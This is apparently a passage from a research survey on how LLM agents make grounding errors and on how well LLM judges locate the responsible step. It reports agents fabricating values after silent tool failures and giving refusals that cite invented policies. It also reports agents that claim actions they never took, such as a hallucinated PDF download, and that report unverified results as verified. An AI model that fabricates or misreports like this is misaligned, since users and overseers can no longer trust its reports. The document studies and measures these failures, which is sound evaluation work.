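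Judges did better on totals than on single cases. When Zhang and colleagues counted how often each Magentic-One agent was to blame, all three methods ranked the web-browsing agent first, as the annotators had, and two of the three also matched the annotators' top two. The researchers conclude that judges are more useful for statistics than for single cases. The evidence is thin, since the comparison covers only four agents. Errors on single runs can cancel out in a total, but a consistent bias does not, and a judge that blamed the web-browsing agent every time would also have ranked it first.

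Later judges have done better on the same labels. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentScope, which turns a run into a graph of steps, uses separate LLM checks for ten kinds of failure, and then picks one of the failures it found. Its highest scores are 38.1% on the generated teams and 25.9% on Magentic-One, both with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

Much of this gain on the generated teams comes from the newer model. With the original step-by-step prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 36.5% there, a difference of two runs out of 126 from AgentScope's result. On Magentic-One, AgentScope found six more of the 58 steps than the old prompt when neither was given the correct answer, but with GPT-5.1 the old prompt did slightly better. Bi and colleagues reran the old prompt with GPT-4o on the Magentic-One runs and got 15.5% to 17.2%, about twice the original result. A gain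 of five or six runs may therefore be due to the set-up as much as the method.

### Hallucinations traced to one step

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to hallucinations in AgentHallu, a benchmark of 693 runs from seven agent frameworks. The final answer is wrong in 443 of the runs, and annotators labeled each of these with the step responsible and one of five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Runs | Average step accuracy of five proprietary models |
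|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | False facts in a plan, subgoals that do not fit the task | 67 | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | Bad queries, wrong passages, misleading summaries | 82 | 34.6% |
| Reasoning | Faulty inference or calculation | 118 | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | Incorrect messages from the user | 73 | 47.9% |
| Tool use | Missing, unnecessary or conflicting calls, wrong arguments | 103 | 11.6% |

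Few of these are clearly grounding errors. The best matches are plans that introduce nonexistent or misleading facts (37 runs) and summaries that misrepresent what the agent retrieved (46 runs), which together make up 19% of the 443 runs. An agent that believes a user's false message is still faithful to its evidence, and an agent that leaves out a tool call hasn't made a claim by doing so. Liu and colleagues also balanced the categories, so their shares do not show how common each type is.

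When the judge read the whole run at once, the best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 scored 32.7% this way and 42.7% when it judged step by step, but the step-by-step method used more than three times as many tokens. That method may have an advantage here because it stops at the first error it notices, and the annotators had traced errors back to their source.

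Tool-use errors were by far the hardest to locate. In Liu and colleagues' results table, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, and GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% expected from guessing. (In their text, they attribute the 11.6% to Gemini-2.5-Pro, which has 14.6% in the table.) These errors may be hard to locate partly because a missing tool call leaves nothing in the trace for a judge to notice.

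The benchmark treats a run as hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, so every such run needs a responsible step, whether or not it contains a grounding error. A judge also loses a point if it spots invented information in a run that ended with the right answer. This penalty probably lowers the scores for deciding whether a run is hallucinated, where the best F1 was 70.2%. It does not lower step accuracy, which Liu and colleagues compute only on runs with wrong answers.

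The benchmark also excludes every run on which four models (GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) agreed about both the verdict and the step. This removes easy runs, so scores are lower than they would be on a natural sample. The paper doesn't report how many runs were removed. If one run that Gemini-2.5-Pro got right had been removed for every hallucinated run kept, its score on the full set would have been about 71% instead of 41%. At least one of the four models must have been wrong about each remaining run, so their average on those runs in the filtering round could not exceed 75%. This limit does not apply to the other nine models.

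The benchmark also excludes runs that ended without an answer, where the agent gave up or ran out of time. These are easy to recognise as failures. It also leaves out runs of one or two steps, where guessing the faulty step would often succeed.

Some of the gap between the human annotators' 77.9% first-pass agreement on the responsible step and the model judges' 41% or 43% comes from a difference in information. The annotators knew the correct answer and had a worked solution and attributions suggested by language models, whereas the judges saw only the question and the run. Starting from the same suggestions probably also raised the annotators' agreement.

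### Invented and misread information as causes

Barke and colleagues labelled 170 failed runs. 39 come from τ-bench, in which an agent with shop tools serves a simulated customer, and 42 come from Flash, a Microsoft system that investigates incidents in cloud services. Another 44 are Magentic-One runs from Who&When, which they relabelled, and 45 are a mix of runs from Who&When and the MAST collection. They assigned each run one of nine categories, based on the failure from which the agent did not recover. They report percentages for each source, which correspond to the following counts. The counts add up to 169 of the 170 runs.

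| Category | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 52 |
| Failure to follow instructions or the plan | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | 21 |
| Invention of new information | 17 |
| Plan that does not fit the user's intent | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered (policy refusals, logins, paywalls) | 10 |
| System failure | 8 |
| Intent not supported by the tools | 6 |
| Invalid tool call | 1 |

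Misread tool output is the largest category, at 31% of failed runs. Pitre and colleagues found it in only 0.4% of failed debates, where agents often had no tool results to misread.

Each category is defined by a checklist of yes-or-no questions. An error is an invention if the agent made a specific claim that was absent from everything it had seen up to that step, and relied on that claim to choose an action or reach the failing conclusion. This is close to the evidence-set definition but excludes harmless inventions. An error is a misinterpretation if the agent received a relevant output and then reasoned in a way that contradicted it, left out a crucial part, or made a clear logical or arithmetic error about it.

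Together, invented and misread information account for 69 of the 170 failures, or 41%. The true share caused by grounding errors could be lower, because some misreadings are slips in calculation, or higher, because an agent that proceeds on an assumed date or address may be counted under "under-specified user intent". Wang and colleagues found a similar total, 37% of the failed runs they studied, but fabrication (25 runs) was more common than misread or dropped observations (10 runs). All but two of their fabrications came from teams that CaptainAgent generated, so the mix of systems probably explains much of the difference.

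AgentRx is also a method for finding the responsible step. A model writes constraints that the run should satisfy, based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the observations so far. A program or a second model call checks each step against these constraints and records every violation with its evidence. In one run, an agent reported 11 available T-shirt options, and a check that counted the options in the tool's response showed that this number was wrong. A judge then reads the run with the list of violations, the checklist or both, and names the step and category.

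| Source of runs | Median steps | Judge alone | Best AgentRx variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| MAST and Who&When mixture | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 75% over earlier work, measured against an adapted version of the method in Zhang and colleagues, which found 18.8% of the steps on τ-bench. Compared with their own judge without the added evidence, the average relative gain in the table is about 19%, and even this is generous because it uses whichever variant did best in each row. On Magentic-One, the gain is fewer than two runs out of 44. The scores on Flash are high largely because the runs are short, since a random guess among three steps is right a third of the time.

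The violations did help the judge recognise misread tool output. On τ-bench, the judge categorised 66.7% of these failures correctly with the checklist alone and 100% when the violations were added, over three repetitions of eight runs. But a real violation can also lead the judge to miss the cause. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator hallucinated that it had downloaded a PDF and based the rest of its plan on that. The judge attributed the failure to a content-policy block at step 51, which was real but came much later.

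### First mistakes in long runs

Traverse, which Rahman and colleagues published in September 2026, has the longest natural runs of these benchmarks. It has 1,423 runs, and 885 of them contain a marked mistake. The tasks come from SWE-bench, TerminalBench (command-line work) and BixBench (biological data analysis). In the wider collection, runs average 28 steps for SWE-bench, 33 for TerminalBench and 10 for BixBench, and the longest have about 200.

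Annotators marked a step as wrong only if the agent committed to a thought or action that went against the evidence already available and led away from a solution. Failed searches and other passive reading did not count. Two annotators independently located the first mistake, with a kappa of 0.73 for the step, and a third resolved their disagreements. The figures below cover only runs with a mistake and give the share in which the judge named exactly the right step.

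| Judge | SWE-bench | TerminalBench | BixBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

All three major American laboratories had released stronger models by the end of 2026, and those may do better. As in Who&When, many answers were near misses. On SWE-bench, GPT-5.5's answer was within three steps of the labeled step 48.7% of the time. Near misses are likely because wrong steps tend to cluster. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one.

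A judge can also score low because it rarely reports an error at all. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the SWE-bench runs that contained a mistake. When it flagged one of these runs, it named the right step about 23% of the time, close to the 27% for GPT-5.5, which flagged far more runs.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that judges are much better at deciding whether a run contains a mistake than at finding it. They also conclude that judges make this decision more reliably on TerminalBench (F1 up to 88.2%) than on SWE-bench (up to 69.9%), but the difference mostly reflects how many runs in each set contain mistakes. Three-quarters of the TerminalBench runs do, so a judge that flagged every run without reading it would score 85.7% there. The same strategy would score 67.5% on SWE-bench, where only GPT-5.5 did better. BixBench, where flagging everything would score 54%, is the only set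 on which all six judges clearly beat this strategy.

A first mistake does not always cause a failure. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The share was 72% in software engineering, apparently because failing tests and error messages helped the agents correct their mistakes, but 19% in computer use. In about 43% of the failed runs in the wider collection, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Scores for finding the first mistake provide no information about those runs.

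Rahman and colleagues also trained a small model, Scout, to judge every step. They rewarded it for the product of two rates, the share of correct steps it left alone and the share of wrong steps it caught. Calling every step correct therefore earns nothing, whereas it would earn half the reward if the two rates were averaged. Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the large judges on runs held out from its training. Using it to choose among several attempts at each task raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%. This second result shows skill at judging whole runs, because Scout only had to pick the attempt it rated most likely to be correct, not locate the mistakes in the others.

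### Disputed labels

Barke and colleagues disagree with one of the Who&When labels. Who&When gives step 3 as the cause of the failure, where a web-browsing agent could not open the documents it needed. The orchestrator then handed the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded the document but at step 33 tried to open it at a path it had invented. Barke and colleagues choose step 33 because the team had recovered from the earlier failure. But step 3 may well be right by the counterfactual definition, since the team would not have needed the second agent if the first had opened the documents. Both labels can be correct answers to different questions, so a judge can give a correct answer to one and be marked wrong against the other.

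Bi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the judges' answers. A single failure can include the step where an error enters, the step where it becomes visible and the step where it settles the outcome. Many of GPT-5.1's answers that they inspected on Who&When named a later step in the same failure as the labelled step, such as a failed check or the submission of the answer. AgentScope is designed to choose the failure that best explains the outcome, whereas Bi and colleagues take the Who&When labels to mark the first mistake. They don't count how many wrong answers this mismatch accounts for. For their own dataset, they planted known errors in successful runs, as Who&When Pro also does, so that at least the step where the error enters is known in advance.

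In a study from November 2026, Wang and colleagues moved many of the labels in the opposite direction, to earlier steps. They had Claude trace each failure to its origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. Of their 95 runs, 88 came from Who&When. In those 88, the origin was the labelled decisive step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. When the origin was earlier, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. In most of the 11 later cases, the agents had repaired the labelled error and failed because of a different one. Without a check against human annotators, the study cannot establish which label is better, but it does show that a reasonable change of definition can change the answer in many runs.

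Agents rarely acted on evidence that contradicted their errors. Such evidence was present in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), but no agent acted on it in 60 of those (88%). In 41 of these 60 runs, no agent mentioned the evidence. In the other 19, agents acknowledged it but carried on. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The 88% applies only to failed runs. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected itself would often have succeeded, so they would not be in the sample. A more informative finding is that something flagged a deviation in 31% of the failed runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that still relied on the old belief.

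Wang and colleagues also searched the text of all 184 Who&When logs, a check that does not depend on Claude's labels. They found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs (45%) ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a call by the orchestrator. In 25 of these runs, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The Who&When labels attribute the failure to the orchestrator in four of the 25 and to another agent, usually the web surfer, in the other 21.

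The crash may not have caused all of these failures. The run with the imagined PDF download appears to have ended with the crash, but it had gone wrong long before. Even so, a judge that usually blames the web surfer will score well on these runs, and the agreement about which Magentic-One agent fails most often is partly based on them. The printed answer also can't be counted as an agent's grounding error, however badly it fits the evidence. Researchers can find the crash with the same text search and report the 26 runs separately, which would leave 32 Magentic-One runs for testing judges.

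## Experiments that plant the error

Annotators disagree about which step caused a failure because they have to work out afterwards what went wrong. Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by planting the fault themselves, so that they know where it is before anyone reads the trace. Some change what a tool returns and watch how the agent responds. Others replace one of the agent's own steps with a faulty one and test whether a judge can find it.

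Planting a fault also gives a rate per opportunity. A recorded run shows the errors an agent made, but nobody usually counts the occasions on which it could have made one and didn't. Suppose experimenters run the order task from the first section 100 times, always with the record set to "pending", and the agent gives a shipping date in 12 of the runs. Then

error rate per opportunity = ungrounded responses ÷ planted opportunities = 12 ÷ 100 = 12%

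The responses still need labels. The experimenters know that the order has not shipped, but a program or a judge has to decide whether "it should be on its way" contradicts that.

### Tool results that contradict memory

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, July 2026) measures how often a model calls a tool and then ignores the result. It has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, which returns a made-up value that contradicts the one the model is likely to remember. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 for a share that stood at about $180 in the training data. A model that answers $247.83 has used the tool's result, while one that answers $180 has probably relied on memory. The other 250 tasks are general questions that need no tool, so a model that calls tools indiscriminately does badly on them.

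The model first decides whether to call a tool, then receives the planted result and writes its answer with the tools switched off. The finance prompt, which Soni prints in full, tells the model to treat the tool's value as the truth even if it contradicts the model's memory. A model that ignores the result therefore also breaks an explicit instruction.

The main measure is

Result-Ignore Rate = responses that called the tool but did not use its result ÷ 750

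The denominator of this rate includes tasks on which the model never called the tool and so had no result to ignore. The last column of the table gives the rate per opportunity, which is this rate divided by the share of tasks on which the model called the tool.

| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented extra output | Ignored the result, per task with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
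| Grok-4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 38.3% |

The main comparison covers 19 models, none of them among the strongest available by the end of 2026. The median Result-Ignore Rate was 2.8%, and only the two Llama models exceeded 6%.

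Skipping the tool was more common than ignoring it for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Many of these skips are presumably grounding errors too, since a model that states a share price without looking it up has no observation to support it. But the label also covers refusals, so the two columns can't simply be added. Two further models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no working tool calls, but in several cases they still wrote "Per", followed by a tool's name and plausible values. Soni classes this as skipping and leaves both models off the leaderboard, so the headline figures exclude these clear cases of invention.

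The rate varied widely between domains, with a median of 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity when the two Llama models are excluded. These percentages match 18 and 1 out of 147 tasks and can't come from all 150 in each domain, so Soni probably counted only tasks on which the model called a tool. Soni suggests that finance is harder because models have memorized plausible share prices and market values. But the benchmark doesn't test what each model has memorized, and a trap creates no conflict if the model has memorized nothing relevant. Asking the same questions without tools would show which traps work on which models.

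The domain figures also depend on a rule-based program that labels a result as ignored if the answer lacks the expected value, so it can mislabel a faithful answer that states the value differently. To check the program, Soni had two LLM judges label the same traces. Kappa was 0.65 and 0.66 between the program and each judge, and 0.77 between the judges. In 8.4% of cases, the judges agreed on a different label from the program's. Using the majority label raised the average share of correct tool use from 71.1% to 75.0%.

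The program therefore seems somewhat too strict, and this may matter most in finance. Agreement among the three labellers was lowest there, at 0.51 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two labellers), against 0.71 in cybersecurity. Labelling problems may explain part of the gap between the domains. Soni reports no check against human labels.

### Tools that return nothing usable

In ToolFailBench, the tool always returns a value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does when the tool returns no usable result in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or a company's stock records. Each question asks for an exact value, and the model has to call the tool at least once. Every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying does not help.

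Sethi and colleagues mainly tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to give each response one of four labels. An honest report gives no value and cites the failed result as the reason. An unfaithful refusal also gives no value but cites a false reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist. A hedged response gives a value with a warning, and a fabrication gives one without a warning. They call fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", and their main figures combine the two.

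These figures come from 688 of the questions. The other 336 asked for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so a model could truthfully say it had no access to it. The judge tended to mark such refusals as unfaithful, but a human annotator rejected all ten such labels in a sample. Even with a planted fault, the judge needed information about the tool's purpose to label the response correctly.

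The neutral prompt contained no instruction about tool results. The deployment prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The table gives the share of dishonest responses, out of 86 questions per cell.

| What the tool returned | Status shown | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
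| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Result without the necessary field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All | | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Fabrications alone made up 8.4% of responses under the neutral prompt and 13.95% under the deployment prompt. The fabrication rate also rose under the deployment prompt in the three other models tested, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

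The status returned by the tool seems to matter a great deal. Under the deployment prompt, the model gave no dishonest responses in the 172 cases where the tool returned an error, but 97 in the 516 cases where it returned success (18.8%). The model can evidently report a failure when the tool returns an error, but it is much less reliable when it has to detect the failure itself.

But the two groups also differ in what they return in place of the value. A timeout returns nothing, whereas a redacted result has a placeholder. Results with no data, or cut off before the value, are closer to a timeout, and they produced dishonest responses only 8.1% and 3.5% of the time. The placeholder probably accounts for much of the 45.3%. A direct test would return the same redacted result with an error status. Sethi and colleagues propose converting silent failures into reported ones, but leave it for future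 work.

Their definition of fabrication also covers more than grounding errors. It includes invented values, such as a balance of $4,182.30, and what they call relay, where the model repeats the unusable content and tells the user that the balance is "#Zx!!". That answer is useless, but it is faithful to the tool's output, like "Store A" in the first section.

Sethi and colleagues do not count relayed and invented values separately, but their table suggests that the model often relayed bad values. Redacted, garbled and outdated results all leave something where the value should be. Together they produced 46 of the 70 dishonest responses under the neutral prompt and 75 of the 97 under the deployment prompt. The other three faults marked "ok" produced 22 under each prompt. The deployment prompt's instruction to use the tool's value seems to have made the model repeat bad values more often,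 but not invent more.

The prompts of existing agent frameworks produced similar or higher rates, at 12.1% for smolagents, 13.4% for LlamaIndex and 24.7% for CrewAI. The LlamaIndex and CrewAI figures come from a simpler procedure that also included the out-of-scope questions. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails.

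They then added an instruction to the deployment prompt requiring the model to write a line before its answer giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 out of 688. Instructions that told the model to check the result, but gave it no failure status to declare, left 31 or 45 dishonest responses. This supports their view that the model answers partly because the prompt gives it no alternative. But every tool result in the benchmark is unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would get a perfect score. The experiment can't show whether the extra line would also lead the model to reject good results.

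None of these percentages is a frequency for ordinary use. The 14.1% is an average over eight faults that Sethi and colleagues planted equally often, six of them silent. If half the failures had been silent, the same behaviour would have given 9.4%. For a working system, the calculation is

errors per tool call = Σ (share of calls with fault *i*) × (error rate given fault *i*)

The experiment estimates only how often a dishonest response follows a call that returns a redacted value marked "ok". How often such calls occur has to be measured from the logs of real systems. If one call in 200 returned such a value, a rate of 45.3% would mean a dishonest response in about 0.23% of all calls, and if one in 20 did, about 2.3%.

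An agent can also trust a tool too much. On ToolFailBench's trap tasks, a correct response passes on a value that the experimenter made up, and Grok-4.3 did this in 98% of the tasks on which it called the tool. Its instructions required this, but the same behaviour is a fault when a tool is broken and nobody has told the agent. When the prompt told the model to rely on the tool, dishonest responses to outdated results rose from 6 to 16 out of 86. A prompt that stops agents from ignoring good results may therefore make them accept more bad ones, and a benchmark that tests for only one of these faults will favour agents that avoid it, even if they are prone to the other.

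### Freezing a run before a likely error

MIRAGE-Bench, the source of the password example in the first section, sets up a situation where a hallucination is likely instead of inserting an error. It freezes a run at that point and has the model choose only the next action. In the password example, that point would be just after the failed click. The benchmark tests whether the action contradicts the task instructions, the history of the run or the current observation, all of which belong to the evidence set Eₜ from the first section.

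Freezing the run gives every model the same chance to make the error. In a full run, a careful model might never reach the risky screen, or might reach it with different information. But a test of one action can't show whether the agent would have noticed and corrected its mistake a step later. The error rate should also be much higher at the frozen moments than on ordinary steps, because those moments are risky by design.

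### Errors planted in the agent's own steps

*Who&When Pro* (2026) plants errors to study the task of finding the step responsible for a failure. It extends the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues to 12,326 failed runs from 26 existing benchmarks, covering text, images and video. The procedure replays the first part of a successful run exactly, then injects a failure.

Suppose the refund run from the previous section also has a successful version, in which the agent enters order 4471 at step 4. The experimenters replay steps 1 to 3, make the agent enter 4417 at step 4, and let the run continue to the wrong refund. They can label the responsible agent, the step and the type of error because they chose all three. Annotators of natural failures have to imagine what would have happened without the error, but here the successful run shows that the task succeeds with the right entry at step 4.

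*DeFA* (2026), a method for tracing failures that was tested on 300 of the text runs, reports that some runs have more than one acceptable label. The official scoring has separate measures for the agent, the step and the type, and a fourth that requires all three to be right.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judges on planted and natural failures. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna read the log step by step, it found the planted step in 63.6% of runs. On the natural failures in Who&When, it found the labelled step in 32.0% of runs by generated teams and 19.0% of Magentic-One runs. When it read the whole log at once, it found the planted step in 33.3% of runs, compared with 25.7% for a random guess.

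Planting may favour the step-by-step method. The steps before the planted error come from a successful run, so there should be fewer earlier mistakes for the judge to stop at. The all-at-once scores also look too low. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* that the older and smaller Qwen2.5-14B named the right step in 62.3% of the text runs, averaged across frameworks. Jin and colleagues report 21.1% for the newer Qwen3.5-27B reading the whole run at once. The prompt or the numbering of the steps probably explains much of this difference.

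Naming the type of error was much harder. Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.14, averaged over the 14 types that occur in the text runs, and it correctly identified the agent, step and type together 15.9% of the time. A judge that can find the faulty step may still be of little use for counting how often each type of error occurs.

### The same methods on natural failures

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a set of 220 natural failures, by running CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the code-repair system SWE-agent. Annotators working independently reached a Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the uncertain cases together.

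Unlike Who&When, TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Checking grounding requires both, because nobody can tell whether an agent misread its input without seeing that input. When Chen and colleagues had a judge search the traces with tools, it found the right step in 30% of runs with the full record but in only 17% with the agents' outputs alone. They also estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be reliably traced to a step from the outputs. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a gain of six runs.

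Duan and colleagues tested the same methods on planted and natural failures. Their own method, RecordRoute, learns from labelled runs which words and word fragments distinguish the responsible step from the others in the same run. ASCon, an earlier method, also learns from labelled runs. The three language models had no training on these benchmarks. The natural failures are 218 runs from TraceElephant and 126 runs from Who&When, as used in *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing agents.

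| Method | Who&When Pro (planted) | CatchBench (natural) | TraceElephant (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average candidate steps per run | 6.1 | 8.7 | 27.1 |
| Random guess | 31.1% | 11.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 7.9% | 12.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45.9% | 19.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3% | 18.3% | 23.9% |
| ASCon (trained) | 77.1% | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| RecordRoute (trained) | 88.5% | 37.5% | 27.1% |

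The figures for Who&When Pro are averages across agent frameworks. When every run has equal weight, RecordRoute finds 90.9% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant.

The length of the runs explains only part of this drop. CatchBench runs are nearly as short as the planted ones, yet RecordRoute scores 37.5% on them and Qwen2.5-14B falls from 62.3% to 18.3%. RecordRoute also had far fewer natural failures to train on, but this can't explain Qwen2.5-14B's drop, because it wasn't trained on either set.

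The planted errors also differ from natural ones in position. The error is in the last step in 49.4% of the planted text runs, but in only 2.3% of the TraceElephant runs and 0.8% of the CatchBench runs. About half of the planted errors therefore have no later steps to spread to. Late errors also seem easier to find. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, Chen and colleagues found that a judge located 52% of the errors that occurred in the last third of a run and 8% of those in the first third.

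The wording of the planted steps may also reveal them. RecordRoute compares strings and cannot check a claim against an observation. It still found 86.75% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues removed the task and masked the content words, so it must have relied largely on form, such as sentence patterns or the layout of a tool call. Some kinds of error may naturally leave such traces, but the injection procedure could also have produced them.

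These cues seem partly specific to each framework. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on frameworks that were not in its training data, it found 49.0% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the method that always names the last step. On TraceElephant, where such cues are presumably absent, RecordRoute found only seven more of the 218 errors than Qwen2.5-14B.

Some of the drop must also come from the labels on the natural failures, since no judge can match labels on which careful annotators disagree. The two benchmarks also define the responsible step differently. Chen and colleagues label the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If one agent states a hallucinated fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors lets it through, they blame the verifier. Who&When Pro labels the step with the planted error. If a verifier missed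 a planted hallucination, the two benchmarks would therefore label different steps, even though the source of the false statement is known.

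## Agreement between LLM judges and human annotators

Most large counts of errors in natural runs rely on an LLM judge because, unlike in runs with planted errors, nobody knows beforehand where the errors are. Researchers usually test such a judge by having people label some of the same runs, then report a single kappa. That number doesn't show how often the judge flags clean runs, which can be as much as half the time. It also means little unless readers know how well two people would have agreed.

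### One judge and one reader per run

Badave and colleagues built the Trajel dataset from 225 runs in a simulated industrial setting, where agents for sensor data, failure modes, forecasting and work orders look after equipment such as chillers. Six models, identified only by number, answered up to 42 questions each. In one run, the agents were asked whether the water flow in Chiller 6 had shown anomalies in a certain week. The anomaly-detection tool returned an empty result, but the summarizing agent reported that anomalies had been detected.

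For each run, an LLM judge and a human reviewer each recorded whether it contained a hallucination, what type it was, and where it occurred. One run is missing the human yes-or-no label, which leaves 224 runs with one.

| | Human: hallucination | Human: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 141 | 36 | 177 |
| Judge: none | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 71 | 224 |

The two agree on 141 + 35 = 176 runs:

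observed agreement = 176/224 = 0.7857

chance agreement = (153/224 × 177/224) + (71/224 × 47/224) = 0.6062

κ = (0.7857 − 0.6062) / (1 − 0.6062) ≈ 0.456

If the human labels are correct, three more rates follow from the same table:

- Recall, the share of hallucinated runs that the judge flagged, is 141/153 = 92.2%.
- Precision, the share of flagged runs that were hallucinated, is 141/177 = 79.7%.
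- Specificity, the share of clean runs that the judge left alone, is 35/71 = 49.3%.

The first two look respectable mainly because hallucinations were so common. A judge that flagged every run without reading it would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 68.3% and an F1 of 0.812, compared with an F1 of 0.855 for the real judge. The real judge had low specificity, raising a false alarm on about half of the clean runs. The reviewers noticed that it often mistook repetition for hallucination and sometimes labelled a failed tool call as a factual hallucination when the agent was only reporting the failure.

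Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but each reviewer's file contained the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. If some reviewers looked at the verdict too early, the true agreement is lower than 0.456.

Badave and colleagues had only one person review each run, so they did not measure agreement between human reviewers. They use "inter-annotator agreement" to mean the kappa between judge and human. The agreement rates they give for their two groups of reviewers, 64.9% and 59.7%, also seem to measure each group's agreement with the judge.

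### The types closest to grounding errors

Agreement varied widely between the five types of hallucination.

| Type | Meaning | Human labels | Judge labels | Both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agent acts outside its role | 49 | 42 | 33 | 88.9% | 0.656 |
| Procedural | Agent skips, reorders or invents a required step | 95 | 104 | 78 | 80.9% | 0.613 |
| Factual | Claim contradicts the true data | 65 | 74 | 50 | 82.7% | 0.595 |
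| Logical | Conclusion does not follow from its premises | 21 | 10 | 4 | 89.8% | 0.211 |
| Referential | Agent cites something absent from the earlier steps | 17 | 10 | 3 | 90.7% | 0.176 |

Raw agreement is highest for referential errors because both labellers left that label off nearly every run, but kappa is lowest for them. The judge found only 3 of the 17 referential errors and 4 of the 21 logical ones. With so few cases, the 95% intervals for kappa are wide, roughly −0.16 to 0.51 for referential errors and −0.10 to 0.52 for logical ones. Both kappas are still probably lower than the kappa for factual errors, which has an interval of about 0.48 to 0.71.

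These two types also come closest to the evidence-set definition of a grounding error. Badave and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the need to combine evidence from several steps. A reader has to check every earlier observation to establish that an agent has cited a result it never received.

That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the rest of the table. Procedural and scope errors have the highest kappas, yet they need even more context by the paper's own account, since the reader must also know the prescribed workflow or the agent's role.

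A simpler explanation may be that the judge's prompt includes the question, the expected answer, the agent's thinking and its final response, but not the tool results. Unless the agent repeats those results in its thinking, the judge can't tell whether an earlier result contained what the agent cites. It can often catch a factual error, though, by comparing the response with the expected answer.

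The prompt also defines a referential error more narrowly, as a reference to entities, systems or tools that do not exist, so inventing a reading from a real sensor would not count. The narrower definition can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt also redefines scope errors, as answering a different question, and agreement was highest on those.

The 0.176 agreement figure doesn't cover all grounding errors. The invented anomaly in Chiller 6 is plainly a grounding error, but Badave and colleagues class it as procedural and factual. Reviewers must have put many other grounding errors in those two categories, where the judge's agreement with them was much higher. The judge and reviewer both flagged 141 runs, but they chose the same set of types for only 82 of them.

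### Correcting a judged rate

A judge with known error rates can in principle still give a usable total. The rate it reports has two parts, the hallucinated runs that it catches and the clean runs that it flags by mistake:

judged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

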